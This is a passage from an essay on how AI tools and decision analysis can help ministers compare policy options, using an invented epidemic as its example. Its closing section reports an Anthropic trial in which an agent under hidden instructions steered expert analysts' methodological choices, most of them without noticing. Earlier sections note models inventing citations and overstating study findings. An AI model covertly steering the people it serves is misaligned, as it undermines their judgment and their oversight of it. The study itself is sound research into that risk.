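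Some options have no sponsor. For example, the ministers could bring the summer holiday forward, which would close schools during the peak without losing much teaching over the year. No department is likely to propose this, because teachers, parents and holiday companies would all complain. A language model can write the best case for the idea, but officials should also have it write the best case against, since it can produce a fluent argument for a bad idea. A simulation can search thousands of combinations of measures, but only measures that someone has put into its equations.

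Finally, the list should always include doing nothing new. In the example, this might mean 9,000 deaths and £1 billion in public costs. Some parents would keep their children at home anyway, so without this option to compare against, ministers might credit a package with a fall in infections that would have happened regardless. Waiting two weeks and then deciding is a separate option, because it commits the cabinet to reconsidering.

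Even with these measures, an agency keeps its veto if it runs the software and can delete what it dislikes. It would be safer for the central staff who serve all three ministers to run the software.

### What officials did with Policy Atlas

British officials have tried out Policy Atlas, a tool for the first of these tasks. Nesta, a research and innovation foundation, built it to find out what other governments have attempted and whether it worked. Nesta's *Using AI to generate policy blueprints* describes an early version that searched an index of more than 250 million research publications. Nesta was also testing a second database of about 18 million government and think-tank documents. Language models screened the results for relevance and picked out the problems, measures and outcomes in each document, with links to the originals.

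In late 2025 Nesta began piloting an AI tool on live policy questions. Forty people at the Department of Health and Social Care and ten at the Cabinet Office have taken part, as Kanders reports in *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (2026). They mostly used the tool to learn about an unfamiliar area, find evidence and compare what other countries had done. A research officer at the health department had to find out quickly which policies other jurisdictions used and how good the evidence was. The tool saved the officer a lot of time, but understanding and weighing the evidence took as long as before. When the deadline is fixed, that is a reason to spend the time saved on weighing the evidence rather than collecting more.

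Former advisers at 10 Downing Street told Nesta that they would use such a tool even earlier, to check whether an idea was plausible before asking a department to work on it. That could weaken the departmental veto, because the centre would no longer depend on a sceptical department for its first look at the evidence. A Treasury economist wanted to use it to compile a long list of possible measures. For each foreign policy listed, officials wanted to know its design, the strength of the evidence, its outcomes, costs and risks, what it would take to implement, and whether it would work in Britain.

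Nesta collected this feedback on its own product through usage data, chat channels and short interviews. The pilots are good evidence that officials found the tool useful, but the pilots did not test whether ministers got better options.

### Errors in evidence summaries

A summary can mislead even if every sentence is accurate, because it may give an opinion piece the same authority as a review of forty trials. Policy Atlas' *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* describes how the developers dealt with this problem. At first they had a language model give each document up to five stars, but the ratings were inconsistent and users could not tell how the model chose them.

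The developers then limited the model to reading the title and abstract and deciding what kind of evidence the document contains, while fixed rules supply the score. Systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the research on a question, score highest and expert opinion lowest. Causal studies with small samples lose points. The developers checked the model's classifications against 90 examples labelled by people, and they show users its reasons, which makes a score easier to challenge. But a careless trial can still score as well as a careful one of the same size. Policy Atlas acknowledges that the ranking reflects one view of evidence. An official who wants to know how elderly people experience a care service may learn more from twenty interviews than from a trial.

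Models also overstate what studies found. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the scientific texts behind them. The models often turned a finding about the people studied into a general claim, even when told to be accurate. For example, a model might summarize a study of school closures in three Italian provinces as showing that closing schools works. The odds of such a claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the rate may have fallen. An official can check for this error by asking where each study took place and whom it covered.

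The way officials set up AI to read documents also shapes the evidence ministers see. Turobov and Coyle (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, tried four methods of using AI to analyse 63 United Nations documents and found no technical criterion for choosing between the methods. Someone therefore has to decide how much speed and cost matter compared with depth and oversight.

### Claude's memo on war with Iran

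The World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* describes an attempt to use AI to draft advice for a head of government. Alex de Waal, a research professor at Tufts University, asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to write a 2,000-word memo from the national security adviser to the US president. The memo was to cover the possible outcomes and risks, including how Iran would retaliate, if the US joined an Israeli attack that began by killing Iran's supreme leader. De Waal told Claude to use only material public by 26 February 2026, two days before the real attack. Claude wrote the memo in about four minutes.

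| Scenario in the memo | Probability |
|---|---|
| Iran's government collapses quickly | 10–15% |
| A prolonged regional war | 40–50% |
| A stalemate that strengthens Iran's hardliners | 35–45% |
| A deal with factions of the Revolutionary Guards | Near zero |

Claude also predicted that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers, before the military situation became clear. It warned that Israel and the United States would disagree about which targets to strike and how the war should end. Claude concluded in the memo that the attack would do severe and partly irreversible harm in every scenario. It advised the president to weigh an attack against covert sabotage, firmer commitments to defend Israel, harsher sanctions and new security arrangements in the Gulf.

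This falls short as an options paper because the alternatives that de Waal quotes are only listed in the closing sentence, with no scenarios or probabilities of their own. A president could not compare them with the attack. This is largely due to the prompt, which was limited to the outcomes and risks of one course of action. A request for the five best ways to contain Iran's nuclear programme, each with its likely consequences, would have produced a different document.

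The prediction about the strait came true. The attack of 28 February killed many of Iran's senior leaders, according to CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University. Iran told ships the same day that it was closing the strait, and two days later a Revolutionary Guards official threatened to burn any that tried to pass, Q107 reported in *Iran threatens to set ships on fire*. The danger was easy to name, because Iranian leaders regularly raised the possibility of closing the strait. But Argus Media noted before the war that Iran had never followed through, so Claude's firm prediction went beyond what had happened in earlier confrontations.

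The memo's scenarios are harder to judge for accuracy. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Must Not Rule the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that by May, Iran was claiming permanent control over shipping in the strait. That fits both the prolonged war scenario and the one where hardliners are in charge during a stalemate. Because the two overlap, almost any bad outcome would have made the memo look right.

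A more basic problem is that de Waal ran the exercise after the attack. His prompt described what had already happened, whereas an adviser in February would have had to consider many possible plans. De Waal checked that every source in the memo dated from 26 February or earlier, but later news can influence an answer without appearing among its sources. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives a similar reason for doubting claims that AI beats top forecasters. Those claims rely on questions whose outcomes were already known, and many of the researchers making them admit problems with leaked information.

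De Waal does not know what the real adviser told the president, so he also had no human memo to compare with the model's. The exercise shows that a model can quickly write a readable memo that includes unwelcome warnings. To find out whether a model gives better advice than a human adviser, researchers would need to have both write memos before a decision, seal the memos, and later score them against scenarios that do not overlap.

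### Stating a consequence

An estimate is of little use to ministers if they cannot tell where it came from or how far to trust it. Each estimate needs a range, a source, a level of confidence and a note of who gains or loses. An invented entry for a four-week closure of secondary schools might look like this.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Range | 600 to 2,000 fewer deaths than doing nothing new, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies inside |
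| Source | The health ministry's epidemic model, with hospital data up to last Friday |
| Confidence | Low, because the model assumes that teenagers will stay at home |
| Who bears it | People over 70 gain most; pupils lose lessons, and some parents lose pay |

The range shows how much the result could vary if the model is broadly right, and the confidence level reflects how likely the model is to be right. A narrow range from a poor model is dangerous because leaders may mistake it for a reliable estimate. For this reason, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses one scale for likelihood and another for confidence in the evidence.

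It is also safer to give probabilities as numbers than as words, because ministers who hear only "likely" will each assume a figure of their own. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for a chance of at least 66 per cent, while British intelligence analysts use it for 55 to 75 per cent.

Averages can hide who is harmed by an option. If half of all pupils are in secondary school, closing those schools for four weeks means the average pupil loses two weeks of school, although half lose four and the rest lose none. The education minister might accept a two-week loss for everyone but reject a four-week loss for children about to sit exams.

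A single probability may not help much even when it is accurate. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, an experienced forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says decision makers also need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less likely. For the school closure, the entry could add that the estimate would roughly halve if most teenagers met up anyway. Ministers would then know to ask about youth clubs and shopping centres.

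### How well AI systems forecast

The best AI systems now predict political and economic events about as well as the best human forecasters. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, still outperformed the best model on a benchmark called ForecastBench, with an error score of 0.081 against 0.101. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters by July 2026.

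Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives later figures on a scale where 100 is perfect foresight and 50 is the score for giving everything a 50 per cent chance. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. Language models without special preparation scored just over 61. A forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9 per cent chance to everything that then happened and 31.1 per cent to everything that did not. Ministers would therefore still face a lot of uncertainty even with the best human or AI forecasts.

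Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human scores date from 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although teams do better. It also suspects that AI systems rely on the prediction-market prices they see. Dominus (2026) supports part of this in *The copier line*, reporting that by August none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had reliably beaten the market price they received. The 527 include the superforecasters, so this result does not show that people are ahead.

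A contest with up-to-date human forecasts largely answers the first objection. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The choice of bots mattered, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

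Most of these questions are about whether something will happen, but ministers want to know what will happen if they act. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that, about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions. The experts he consulted expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Governments tend to close schools when an outbreak is severe, so deaths may be higher where schools have closed, even if the closures saved lives. A minister who asks "how many will die if we close the schools?" could get a figure that reflects how severe outbreaks tend to be when governments close schools. The question should hold severity fixed, for example by asking how deaths would differ between two identical regions if only one closed its schools. Alexander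 explains that an AI system can approach this by forecasting more combinations of circumstances than people could manage. Researchers plan to test this skill on a computer strategy game, which they can replay from the same point with one thing changed.

Tests of AI forecasts on real interventions have had mixed results. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) gave language models the published plans of economics trials and compared their forecasts with results released after the models' training data ended. The errors were small, and the forecast ranges contained the true result about as often as they should have. The ranges were also wider for effects that were harder to predict, as a minister would need them to be.

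*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) had less success with two trials, in Ghana and Sweden, that raised Covid-19 vaccination and tested measures ranging from informational nudges to cash payments. Even with extra training on related trials and a pilot of the trial itself, the models did not reproduce how the measures changed behaviour. When used to make estimates from small human samples more precise, they did no better than a simple regression on four survey items. The difference may lie partly in the task, because forecasting an average effect from a trial's plan does not require a model to imitate each person. It therefore looks safer for the ministers to ask a model directly for the size of an effect than to add up the behaviour of simulated citizens.

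For simulated outbreaks and real Covid-19 and measles figures, more capable models have estimated the upper end of their forecast ranges less accurately than weaker ones, because they predicted that fast growth would continue. A health minister should compare a model's worst case with the epidemiologists' before ordering any closures because of it.

Forecasting can also help the people who do it. Research that Harford cites found that people who enter forecasting contests tend to become less politically polarised. He suspects this is because predicting well requires an open mind. The three ministers could each write down how many deaths a closure would prevent before seeing the software's estimate. If their guesses differ widely, they disagree at least partly about facts.

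### Signs of a bad options paper

Options that differ only in wording are the easiest fault to miss, because language models are good at rewording. "Targeted school restrictions", "a phased approach to attendance" and "flexible local closures" may all mean sending the same pupils home. Officials can check whether the options really differ by comparing who would do what, from which date, and what each option would cost.

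Another fault is placing one sensible option between two absurd ones. Henry Kissinger, national security adviser to President Nixon, joked that officials would offer a president nuclear war, present policy or surrender. In an epidemic, the options might be closing everything for a year, closing secondary schools for a month, or ending all testing. Scoring the options may not expose the trick, because the year-long closure might prevent the most deaths. A better test is whether any serious person would choose either extreme, and whether the paper presents each option in its best form. The option of continuing current policy needs particular care, because a drafter can easily make it look ridiculous.

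Invented sources can go unnoticed through several rounds of review. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report on welfare compliance, prepared with the help of a language model, that cited nonexistent academic papers and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Invented references often pair a real expert with a plausible title, so a familiar name doesn't show that the source exists. Someone has to open every source behind a figure that could change the decision and check that the figure is there. This also catches real sources that don't support the claim.

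A number that is more precise than the evidence supports is another warning sign. A model might estimate that a package will prevent 1,847 deaths when nobody yet knows how the disease spreads among children. Officials can ask for the calculation behind the figure, then ask the same question in several new sessions. If the answers are 1,847, 950 and 3,200, the last digits are meaningless. Consistent answers can still be wrong, since a model can repeat the same mistake. People also produce overly precise numbers without AI. The Ministry of Justice forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits from the probation reform that Gilbert describes, even though the contracts were hard to measure.

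## Comparing the options and showing what each one sacrifices

Suppose the three ministers are comparing five packages. The figures are invented, and each is the middle of a wider range. Targeted protection means regular testing in care homes and hospitals, sick pay for people who isolate, and help for older people who stay at home. Pupils miss a week of school under it because schools send home any class with a case.

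| Package | Deaths | Weeks of schooling lost (average pupil) | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Advice only | 9,000 | 0 | £1bn |
| B. Targeted protection | 6,000 | 1 | £4bn |
| C. B plus closed schools | 5,000 | 6 | £9bn |
| D. General closure | 3,000 | 6 | £25bn |
| E. Closed schools alone | 7,000 | 6 | £7bn |

### Removing dominated options

B results in 1,000 fewer deaths than E, loses five fewer weeks of school and costs £3 billion less. E is therefore dominated, meaning that another option is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A minister who judges by these three criteria has no reason to choose E, however they weight them. Removing E leaves the efficient set, also called the Pareto front, in which each package is better on at least one criterion when compared with any other.

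This step needs no weights, so ministers can accept it even if they disagree about priorities. It can still go wrong if the list of criteria is incomplete. Closing schools takes a weekend, while targeted protection might take three weeks to set up, and officials using a table without a column for speed would remove E without discussing that difference. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written mainly for British officials, warns against removing options before counting their cost, because the worst performer on everything else may be the cheapest. Officials should also check whether B still dominates E at the unfavourable end of B's range. If B might lead to 7,500 deaths and E to 6,500, E should stay for now.

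Cont, Kotlicki and Xu (2021) applied the same test to real policies during the Covid-19 pandemic in *Modelling COVID-19 contagion*. They simulated 133 regions of England and compared policies on deaths over 1,000 days and on how much social contact each policy removed. Shielding elderly people was by far the most effective single measure. Closing schools and restricting workplaces did less than social distancing elsewhere. Restrictions triggered by a region's own case numbers led to about 20,000 fewer deaths on average than restrictions triggered by national figures. The researchers declined to put a price on life and left the choice among efficient policies to policymakers. However, their measure of lost social contact counted a contact in a classroom the same as one in a pub, so it could not have shown an education minister what pupils would lose.

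Sometimes a government can do better on every goal. *Pareto-based evaluation of national responses to COVID-19 pandemic* compared places by their deaths and by the total severity of their lockdowns. By November 2020, the East Asian countries in the study had done better on both than the European countries and American states. The United Kingdom, Belgium and New York State were among the worst. Geography and experience of earlier outbreaks may explain part of the gap, so the comparison does not prove that Britain could have copied South Korea. But it is a reason to look for policies that improve both outcomes before debating how many lives to give up for the economy.

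### Scoring the remaining packages

Deaths, weeks and pounds cannot be added together, so the software converts each to a scale from 0 (the worst package in the efficient set) to 100 (the best). B's 6,000 deaths are halfway between 9,000 and 3,000 and score 50. Its one lost week is five-sixths of the way from six weeks to none and scores 83.3. It costs £21 billion less than the most expensive package, out of a range of £24 billion, so its cost scores 87.5.

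The software then applies each minister's weights from the swing-weighting interviews. For deaths, schooling and cost, in that order, the health minister's weights are 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17 (two-thirds, one-sixth and one-sixth, rounded), the education minister's are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the finance minister's are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. B's total for the finance minister is 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 83.3 + 0.5 × 87.5, or about 75.

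| Package | Deaths score | Schooling score | Cost score | Health minister's total | Education minister's total | Finance minister's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 100 | 33 | 70 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 83 | 88 | 62 | **74** | **75** |
| C | 67 | 0 | 67 | 56 | 33 | 53 |
| D | 100 | 0 | 0 | **67** | 30 | 30 |

D has the highest total for the health minister, and B has the highest for the other two. Zero only marks the worst package on the list, so totals can be compared by their differences but not by their ratios, as the Government Analysis Function explains. The health minister's total for D is twice the total for A, but that doesn't mean D is twice as good.

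The conversion also assumes that the sixth week of lost schooling does as much harm as the first. If pupils can catch up on one week but not on six, B should score above 83 for schooling, and the analyst should replace the straight line with a curve. If a minister answers "it depends", the criteria may not be independent. For example, a lost week may matter more to the education minister when parents are also losing pay. In that case, the analyst should not add up the scores until someone has redefined the criteria.

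The same guide also recommends keeping cost out of the weighted score, unlike in the table. Analysts should score the benefits alone and then compare them with cost. With cost removed, the finance minister's weights for deaths and schooling become 0.6 and 0.4, which gives B 63 points and D 60. The finance minister would therefore prefer B even if D cost no more, although colleagues looking at the combined totals would probably have assumed that the minister objected to D's cost. For the health minister, D scores 80 and B 57, so the choice depends on whether the extra 23 points are worth £21 billion.

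### When the preferred package changes

Sensitivity analysis means changing the weights or the estimates to see when a different option ranks first. The simplest version here varies the weight on deaths and splits the rest equally between schooling and cost. A ranks first if deaths get less than about 23 per cent of the weight, B ranks first from there to about 63 per cent, and D ranks first above that. The health minister gives deaths 67 per cent, which is only slightly above the point where D overtakes B.

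C never ranks first in this test. It would rank first only if schooling got less than about 5 per cent of the weight, and even then only for some ways of dividing the rest. Under C, pupils lose five more weeks of school than under B, and 1,000 fewer people die. Anyone willing to give up that much schooling to prevent those deaths will usually prefer D, which prevents more.

The estimates matter as much as the weights. If B led to 5,550 deaths instead of 6,000, the health minister would also rank it first, and the ministers would agree on what to do despite their different values. If B led to more deaths than expected, the education minister would switch to A rather than D at about 6,800 deaths, and the finance minister would do the same at about 7,100. An epidemic model can easily be wrong by several hundred deaths, so checking B's estimate for an afternoon could do more for agreement than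 spending that time debating the value of life.

Simple mistakes can also decide the result. In a worked example in the UK Government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, raising one criterion's weight from 50 to 60 per cent and lowering two others moves option C from second place to first, by 83 points to 82.5. But the guide gives C's score on another criterion as 40 in its first table and 80 in the two later ones. C comes first only with the score of 80; with 40, it would get 75 points and stay well behind. Before anyone discusses weights, a second person or a program should recalculate the totals from the original figures.

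### What the extra lives cost

Moving from option A to option B prevents 3,000 deaths, but it costs £3 billion and pupils lose one week of schooling. Moving from B to D prevents another 3,000 deaths, but it costs a further £21 billion and pupils lose five more weeks. The cost per death prevented rises from £1 million to £7 million, not counting the lost schooling. Ministers who see only the totals for each option can miss this increase.

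British rules would require this kind of comparison for decisions that involve public spending. Officials may use weighted scoring only to narrow a long list of options. They must then use cost-benefit analysis, which values everything possible in pounds, or cost-effectiveness analysis, which measures the cost of each extra unit of benefit.

The ministers' weights imply prices that can be compared with the £7 million. The health minister's weights value preventing a death at £16 million and a week of schooling at £4 billion. At those prices, the 3,000 extra lives D saves are worth £48 billion, and the extra money and lost schooling come to £41 billion, so D is worth it. At the finance minister's prices of £2.4 million and £1.6 billion, the same lives are worth £7.2 billion and the sacrifice comes to £29 billion, so D is not worth it. Each minister can then ask whether they would pay their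 price for preventing a death elsewhere. A health minister who would refuse a road-safety scheme costing £16 million per life saved may want to reconsider the weights or explain why an epidemic is different.

Trade-off rates like these can change during an epidemic. Donaldson and Mitton (2020), in *Health economics and emergence from COVID-19 lockdown*, observed that politicians denied making trade-offs during the pandemic while plainly making them. They proposed letting health dominate while infections, or the number of people each case infects, are above a threshold, and trading health against the economy below it. The three ministers might follow D while hospitals are close to overflowing and return to the comparison afterwards. Choosing the threshold would still involve the same values.

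### A one-page display

Leaders need a one-page comparison that shows, for each package, what it gives up, who loses, and what a minister would have to believe to rank it first.

| Package | Compared with B | Who loses most | Comes first if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Advice only | 3,000 more deaths; saves £3bn and one week of school | Older and chronically ill people | Deaths get under 23% of the weight |
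| B. Targeted protection | – | People who must isolate for long periods | Deaths get 23–63% |
| C. B plus closed schools | 1,000 fewer deaths; costs £5bn and five weeks more | Pupils with nobody at home to help them; parents who lose shifts | Schooling gets under 5%, and only for some splits of the rest |
| D. General closure | 3,000 fewer deaths; costs £21bn and five weeks more | The same pupils and parents; workers and owners of closed businesses; future taxpayers | Deaths get over 63% |

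A note below the table should explain that the percentages for A, B and D assume equal weights for schooling and cost. It should also say that officials removed E because B is better on every measure, and that the health minister's choice changes if deaths under B fall to about 5,550. Comparing every option with B makes B look like the natural choice, so ministers should be able to switch the comparison to A.

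British ministers had few such comparisons during Covid-19. The official inquiry's summary, reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), found little evidence that substantial economic modelling reached decision-makers in any of the four nations, which made it harder for them to balance the harms. Ministers also kept telling the public that they were "following the science", which wrongly suggested that scientific advice alone decided policy.

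The column on who loses addresses another concern of the inquiry, which recommended a framework for identifying both the people most at risk from a disease and those most likely to suffer from the measures against it. The UK Government (2026) agreed that this was important but declined to require assessments of the effects on children's rights, partly because officials might recite points mechanically. A language model could easily list the same vulnerable groups in the column every time. A useful entry names people who would suffer more under that package than under the others.

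*Optimal shutdown strategies for COVID-19 with economic and mortality costs*, a study of British Columbia, uses a similar display to plot deaths against dollar costs. It marks three strategies on the curve: the cheapest, a moderate shutdown, and the one with the fewest deaths. Smaller charts show how infections, costs and closures would develop under each, which the ministers' table leaves out. The researchers warn readers not to rely on the curve's finer details, because their search program worked poorly. Leaders should see such warnings on the page itself, since few will read an annex.

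### One recommendation or several options

Many leaders would rather have a single recommendation, with good reason. A tired cabinet can act on it at once, and officials who have studied the subject for weeks should be willing to say what they think. A large efficient set can also be unmanageable. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023), a review of methods for helping people choose from such sets, reports that five criteria can produce hundreds of efficient solutions and that even three or four can overwhelm people. Charts become cluttered, and no standard procedure exists for working through them. Software can group similar solutions and show one from each group, but whoever sets up the grouping then decides which solutions the leaders don't see.

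The main argument against a single recommendation is that it hides the values behind it. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a system choosing one point on a Pareto front must use implicit weights, break the tie arbitrarily or defer to a person. It objects that deferring to a person every time does not scale. That is a serious problem for software making thousands of decisions a day, but a manageable one for a cabinet choosing one epidemic policy. People also often form preferences only when they face a choice, so a system that collects weights in advance and returns one answer may use weights that ministers would have changed after seeing the options.

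Organ allocation offers a precedent. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a study by Bertsimas and colleagues that simulated hundreds of rules for distributing donated livers in the United States. The researchers recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distances and how transplants were spread between sicker and less sick patients. They identified the efficient rules and left policymakers to choose among them. Once policymakers adopt a rule, software can rank the patients for each liver, so people make the value judgement once instead of at every transplant.

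For three ministers and four packages, a conditional recommendation seems better than either extreme. Officials could write, "We recommend B, or D if you would give deaths more than about 63 per cent of the weight." That is nearly as quick to read as a plain recommendation, and the health minister can see that the disagreement is about whether deaths should get more than that weight.

### Values without a common scale

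All these calculations assume that a minister can put lives, schooling and money on one scale. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought nobody could do this for human values in general. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he argued that people have many goals, which always compete, and that grading them all on one scale would reduce moral decisions to something a slide rule could do. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, he added that some great goods cannot exist together, so any choice may bring an irreparable loss. On this view, B's higher total would not compensate for the 3,000 people who die under B but would have lived under D.

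Berlin wrote that people must weigh liberty against equality, security and other values, but he rejected the idea that they could do this with a formula. He defended compulsory education, for example, because he thought ignorance was worse than the restraint needed to prevent it.

Joseph Raz gave a more precise argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains with his example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be, so the careers are not equal either. The ministers can use the same test. Suppose the health minister thinks hard and finds neither B nor D better, and officials then cut £100 million from D's cost. If the packages had been equal, D would now be better. If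 the minister is still torn, B and D are incommensurable in Raz's sense, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, accepts that such options exist but denies that they are beyond comparison. She says they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her argument, applied to the ministers, starts with a version of D so expensive that it is clearly worse than B. The cost then falls in small steps to £25 billion. Chang argues that a small change on one criterion cannot turn two comparable options into incomparable ones. Since B and the expensive version are comparable, B and D must be too. Critics compare this to the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to destroy a heap of sand, although removing enough grains does.

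In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that machines should learn to recognise hard choices and bring people in to make them. She thinks a coin toss is a permissible way to choose between incomparable options, but never between options on a par. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), she said that forcing a ranking on such options distorts people's values, and that people should resolve hard choices by committing to one option. For a cabinet, that would mean, for example, choosing B and then governing as people who have decided to keep schools open and care for those most at risk.

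### Replies to the philosophers

Some hard choices become easy with more information, but Wang points out that others would stay hard even with perfect forecasts. This counts against the reply that choices are hard only because of ignorance, and that either B or D is better but the minister cannot tell which. Wang's example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. Even if he had known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, he still would not have known what to do.

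John Broome instead attributes hard choices to vague language. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle whether they are. "Better" may have borderline cases too, so that it is neither true nor false that D is better than B. This explains hard choices without adding a fourth relation. Broome also argued that vagueness rules out incommensurability, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that argument depends on a principle to which other philosophers have found many counterexamples.

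Berlin's point that values differ in kind does not by itself show that options are incommensurable. People who think apples and oranges are quite different can still prefer one mixed bag of fruit to another. Wang also observes that we can't tell hard choices from easy ones by looking at a Pareto front. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake would both be on the front, because each does better on some objective, but nobody would find it hard to choose between them. Likewise, the ministers' efficient set shows that each package has some advantage, but not which choices between packages are hard.

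Wang suggests a way for software to find hard choices. It would run several sets of weights that the person could reasonably hold, and flag the choice as hard if different sets led to different options. B wins throughout the finance minister's range of 50 to 90 points for the deaths swing, so the choice is easy for this minister. If the health minister would accept any weight on deaths from 58 to 72 per cent, B wins at one end and D at the other, and cutting £100 million from D's cost changes neither result. The software should then report a hard choice instead of a narrow win for D. The method still needs someone to say which weights are reasonable, and it requires exact limits for that range even though there may not be any.

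Decision analysts can offer a more modest defence, that the £16 million figure describes an exchange the health minister would accept in this epidemic, not what a life is worth in itself. This defence does not require lives and money to share a natural scale. It answers Berlin well but Raz less well, because a minister who cannot settle on a rate of exchange has none to report. The software should then show that the minister has not settled on a rate, rather than use the middle of the range.

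The ministers can also still act rationally when the options are incommensurable. The economist Amartya Sen argued that choosing an option is justified if no other option is better, and both B and D could meet that test. But a series of such choices can do harm. A cabinet might adopt B, switch after a month to a slightly more expensive version of D because neither seems better, and later return to a B that has become less effective. Each change would be defensible, but together they would leave the country worse off than if the cabinet had kept to its original plan. Broome responds that people who switch should openly reject their earlier decision, while Chang argues that committing to an option creates new reasons to stay with it.

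### What the calculation leaves to judgement

The software could choose an option by averaging the three ministers' weights, but treating the ministers equally is itself a value choice. The averages are 0.42 for deaths and 0.29 each for schooling and cost, which give B 70 points, A 58, C 47 and D 42. D would win only if the health minister's weights counted for about 90 per cent of the average. The cabinet could reasonably give more weight to health in an epidemic, or to the education minister on behalf of children, who cannot vote. Including the transport minister would also change the average, even though the facts about the disease would be the same.

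The ministers made other judgements before anyone mentioned weights. For example, the table counts the death of an 85-year-old the same as that of a 30-year-old. Counting years of life lost instead could make D look less attractive if most of the people it saves are old. Some would call that measure fairer, and others would call it discrimination against the elderly. Software can calculate the totals both ways, but it cannot determine which measure is right.

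The calculation can show that E is worse than B on these criteria and that C suits only a minister who gives schooling almost no weight. It can also show that the choice between B and D depends partly on an uncertain forecast. Even if the forecast is correct, the ministers must still decide whether preventing another 3,000 deaths is worth £21 billion and five weeks of every pupil's schooling.

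## Checking whether the system has brought in its own preferences

Somebody has to produce the figures before the ministers can weigh 3,000 deaths against £21 billion. A language model that does much of this work makes dozens of choices, such as how many months of deaths to count or which foreign outbreak to use as a guide. Often several answers are defensible, and the one a system tends to choose is its lean. DARPA's researchers match a system to a person's values on purpose, but a lean can shape advice without anyone having asked for it. Checking the arithmetic will not reveal a lean, because a lean is not an error.

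### Anthropic's trial with 50 analysts

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) explains that people who use AI agents for expert work usually assume that they themselves still make the decisions that matter. The company tested this assumption in a randomised trial published in October 2026. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics used to work out what causes what, to advise an invented farming cooperative called Greenfields.

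About 40 per cent of the cooperative's members had signed up for a subsidised advisory service. The board planned to extend the service to every farm if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent, and to stop it otherwise. The board had not defined productivity, so the analysts had to make four choices of method before they could recommend anything. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, all of them reasonable.

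Each analyst worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which of two options the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to raise the matter and make the best honest case for its option. It could not invent data or hide unwelcome results, and it had to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know the agent had been assigned a side.

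The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if the agent had no influence. The Chinese technology site 新智元 gives the figure for each choice in *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026).

| Choice | One option | The other option | Analysts who followed the lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield for each unit of operating cost | 92% |
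| How to count farms | Equally | By how much they produce | 90% |
| How to compare farms | By how much they changed after some enrolled | By their level of output, adjusted for other differences | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Those enrolled | All members | 81% |

Some analysts would have picked the agent's option anyway, so the researchers compared analysts whose agent favoured an option with those whose agent favoured its rival. They found that the agent's support for an option raised the chance that an analyst chose it by 72 percentage points.

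Having an opinion beforehand gave analysts limited protection against the agent's influence. In 38 cases, an analyst stated a preference before the agent did. They switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent then disagreed, and 6 per cent of the time when it agreed. One had spent more than 40 minutes reading the material and writing a detailed plan, but accepted the agent's recommendation when it objected to two parts of the plan. The agent gave its view first in 77 per cent of decisions, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial. In 39 per cent of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

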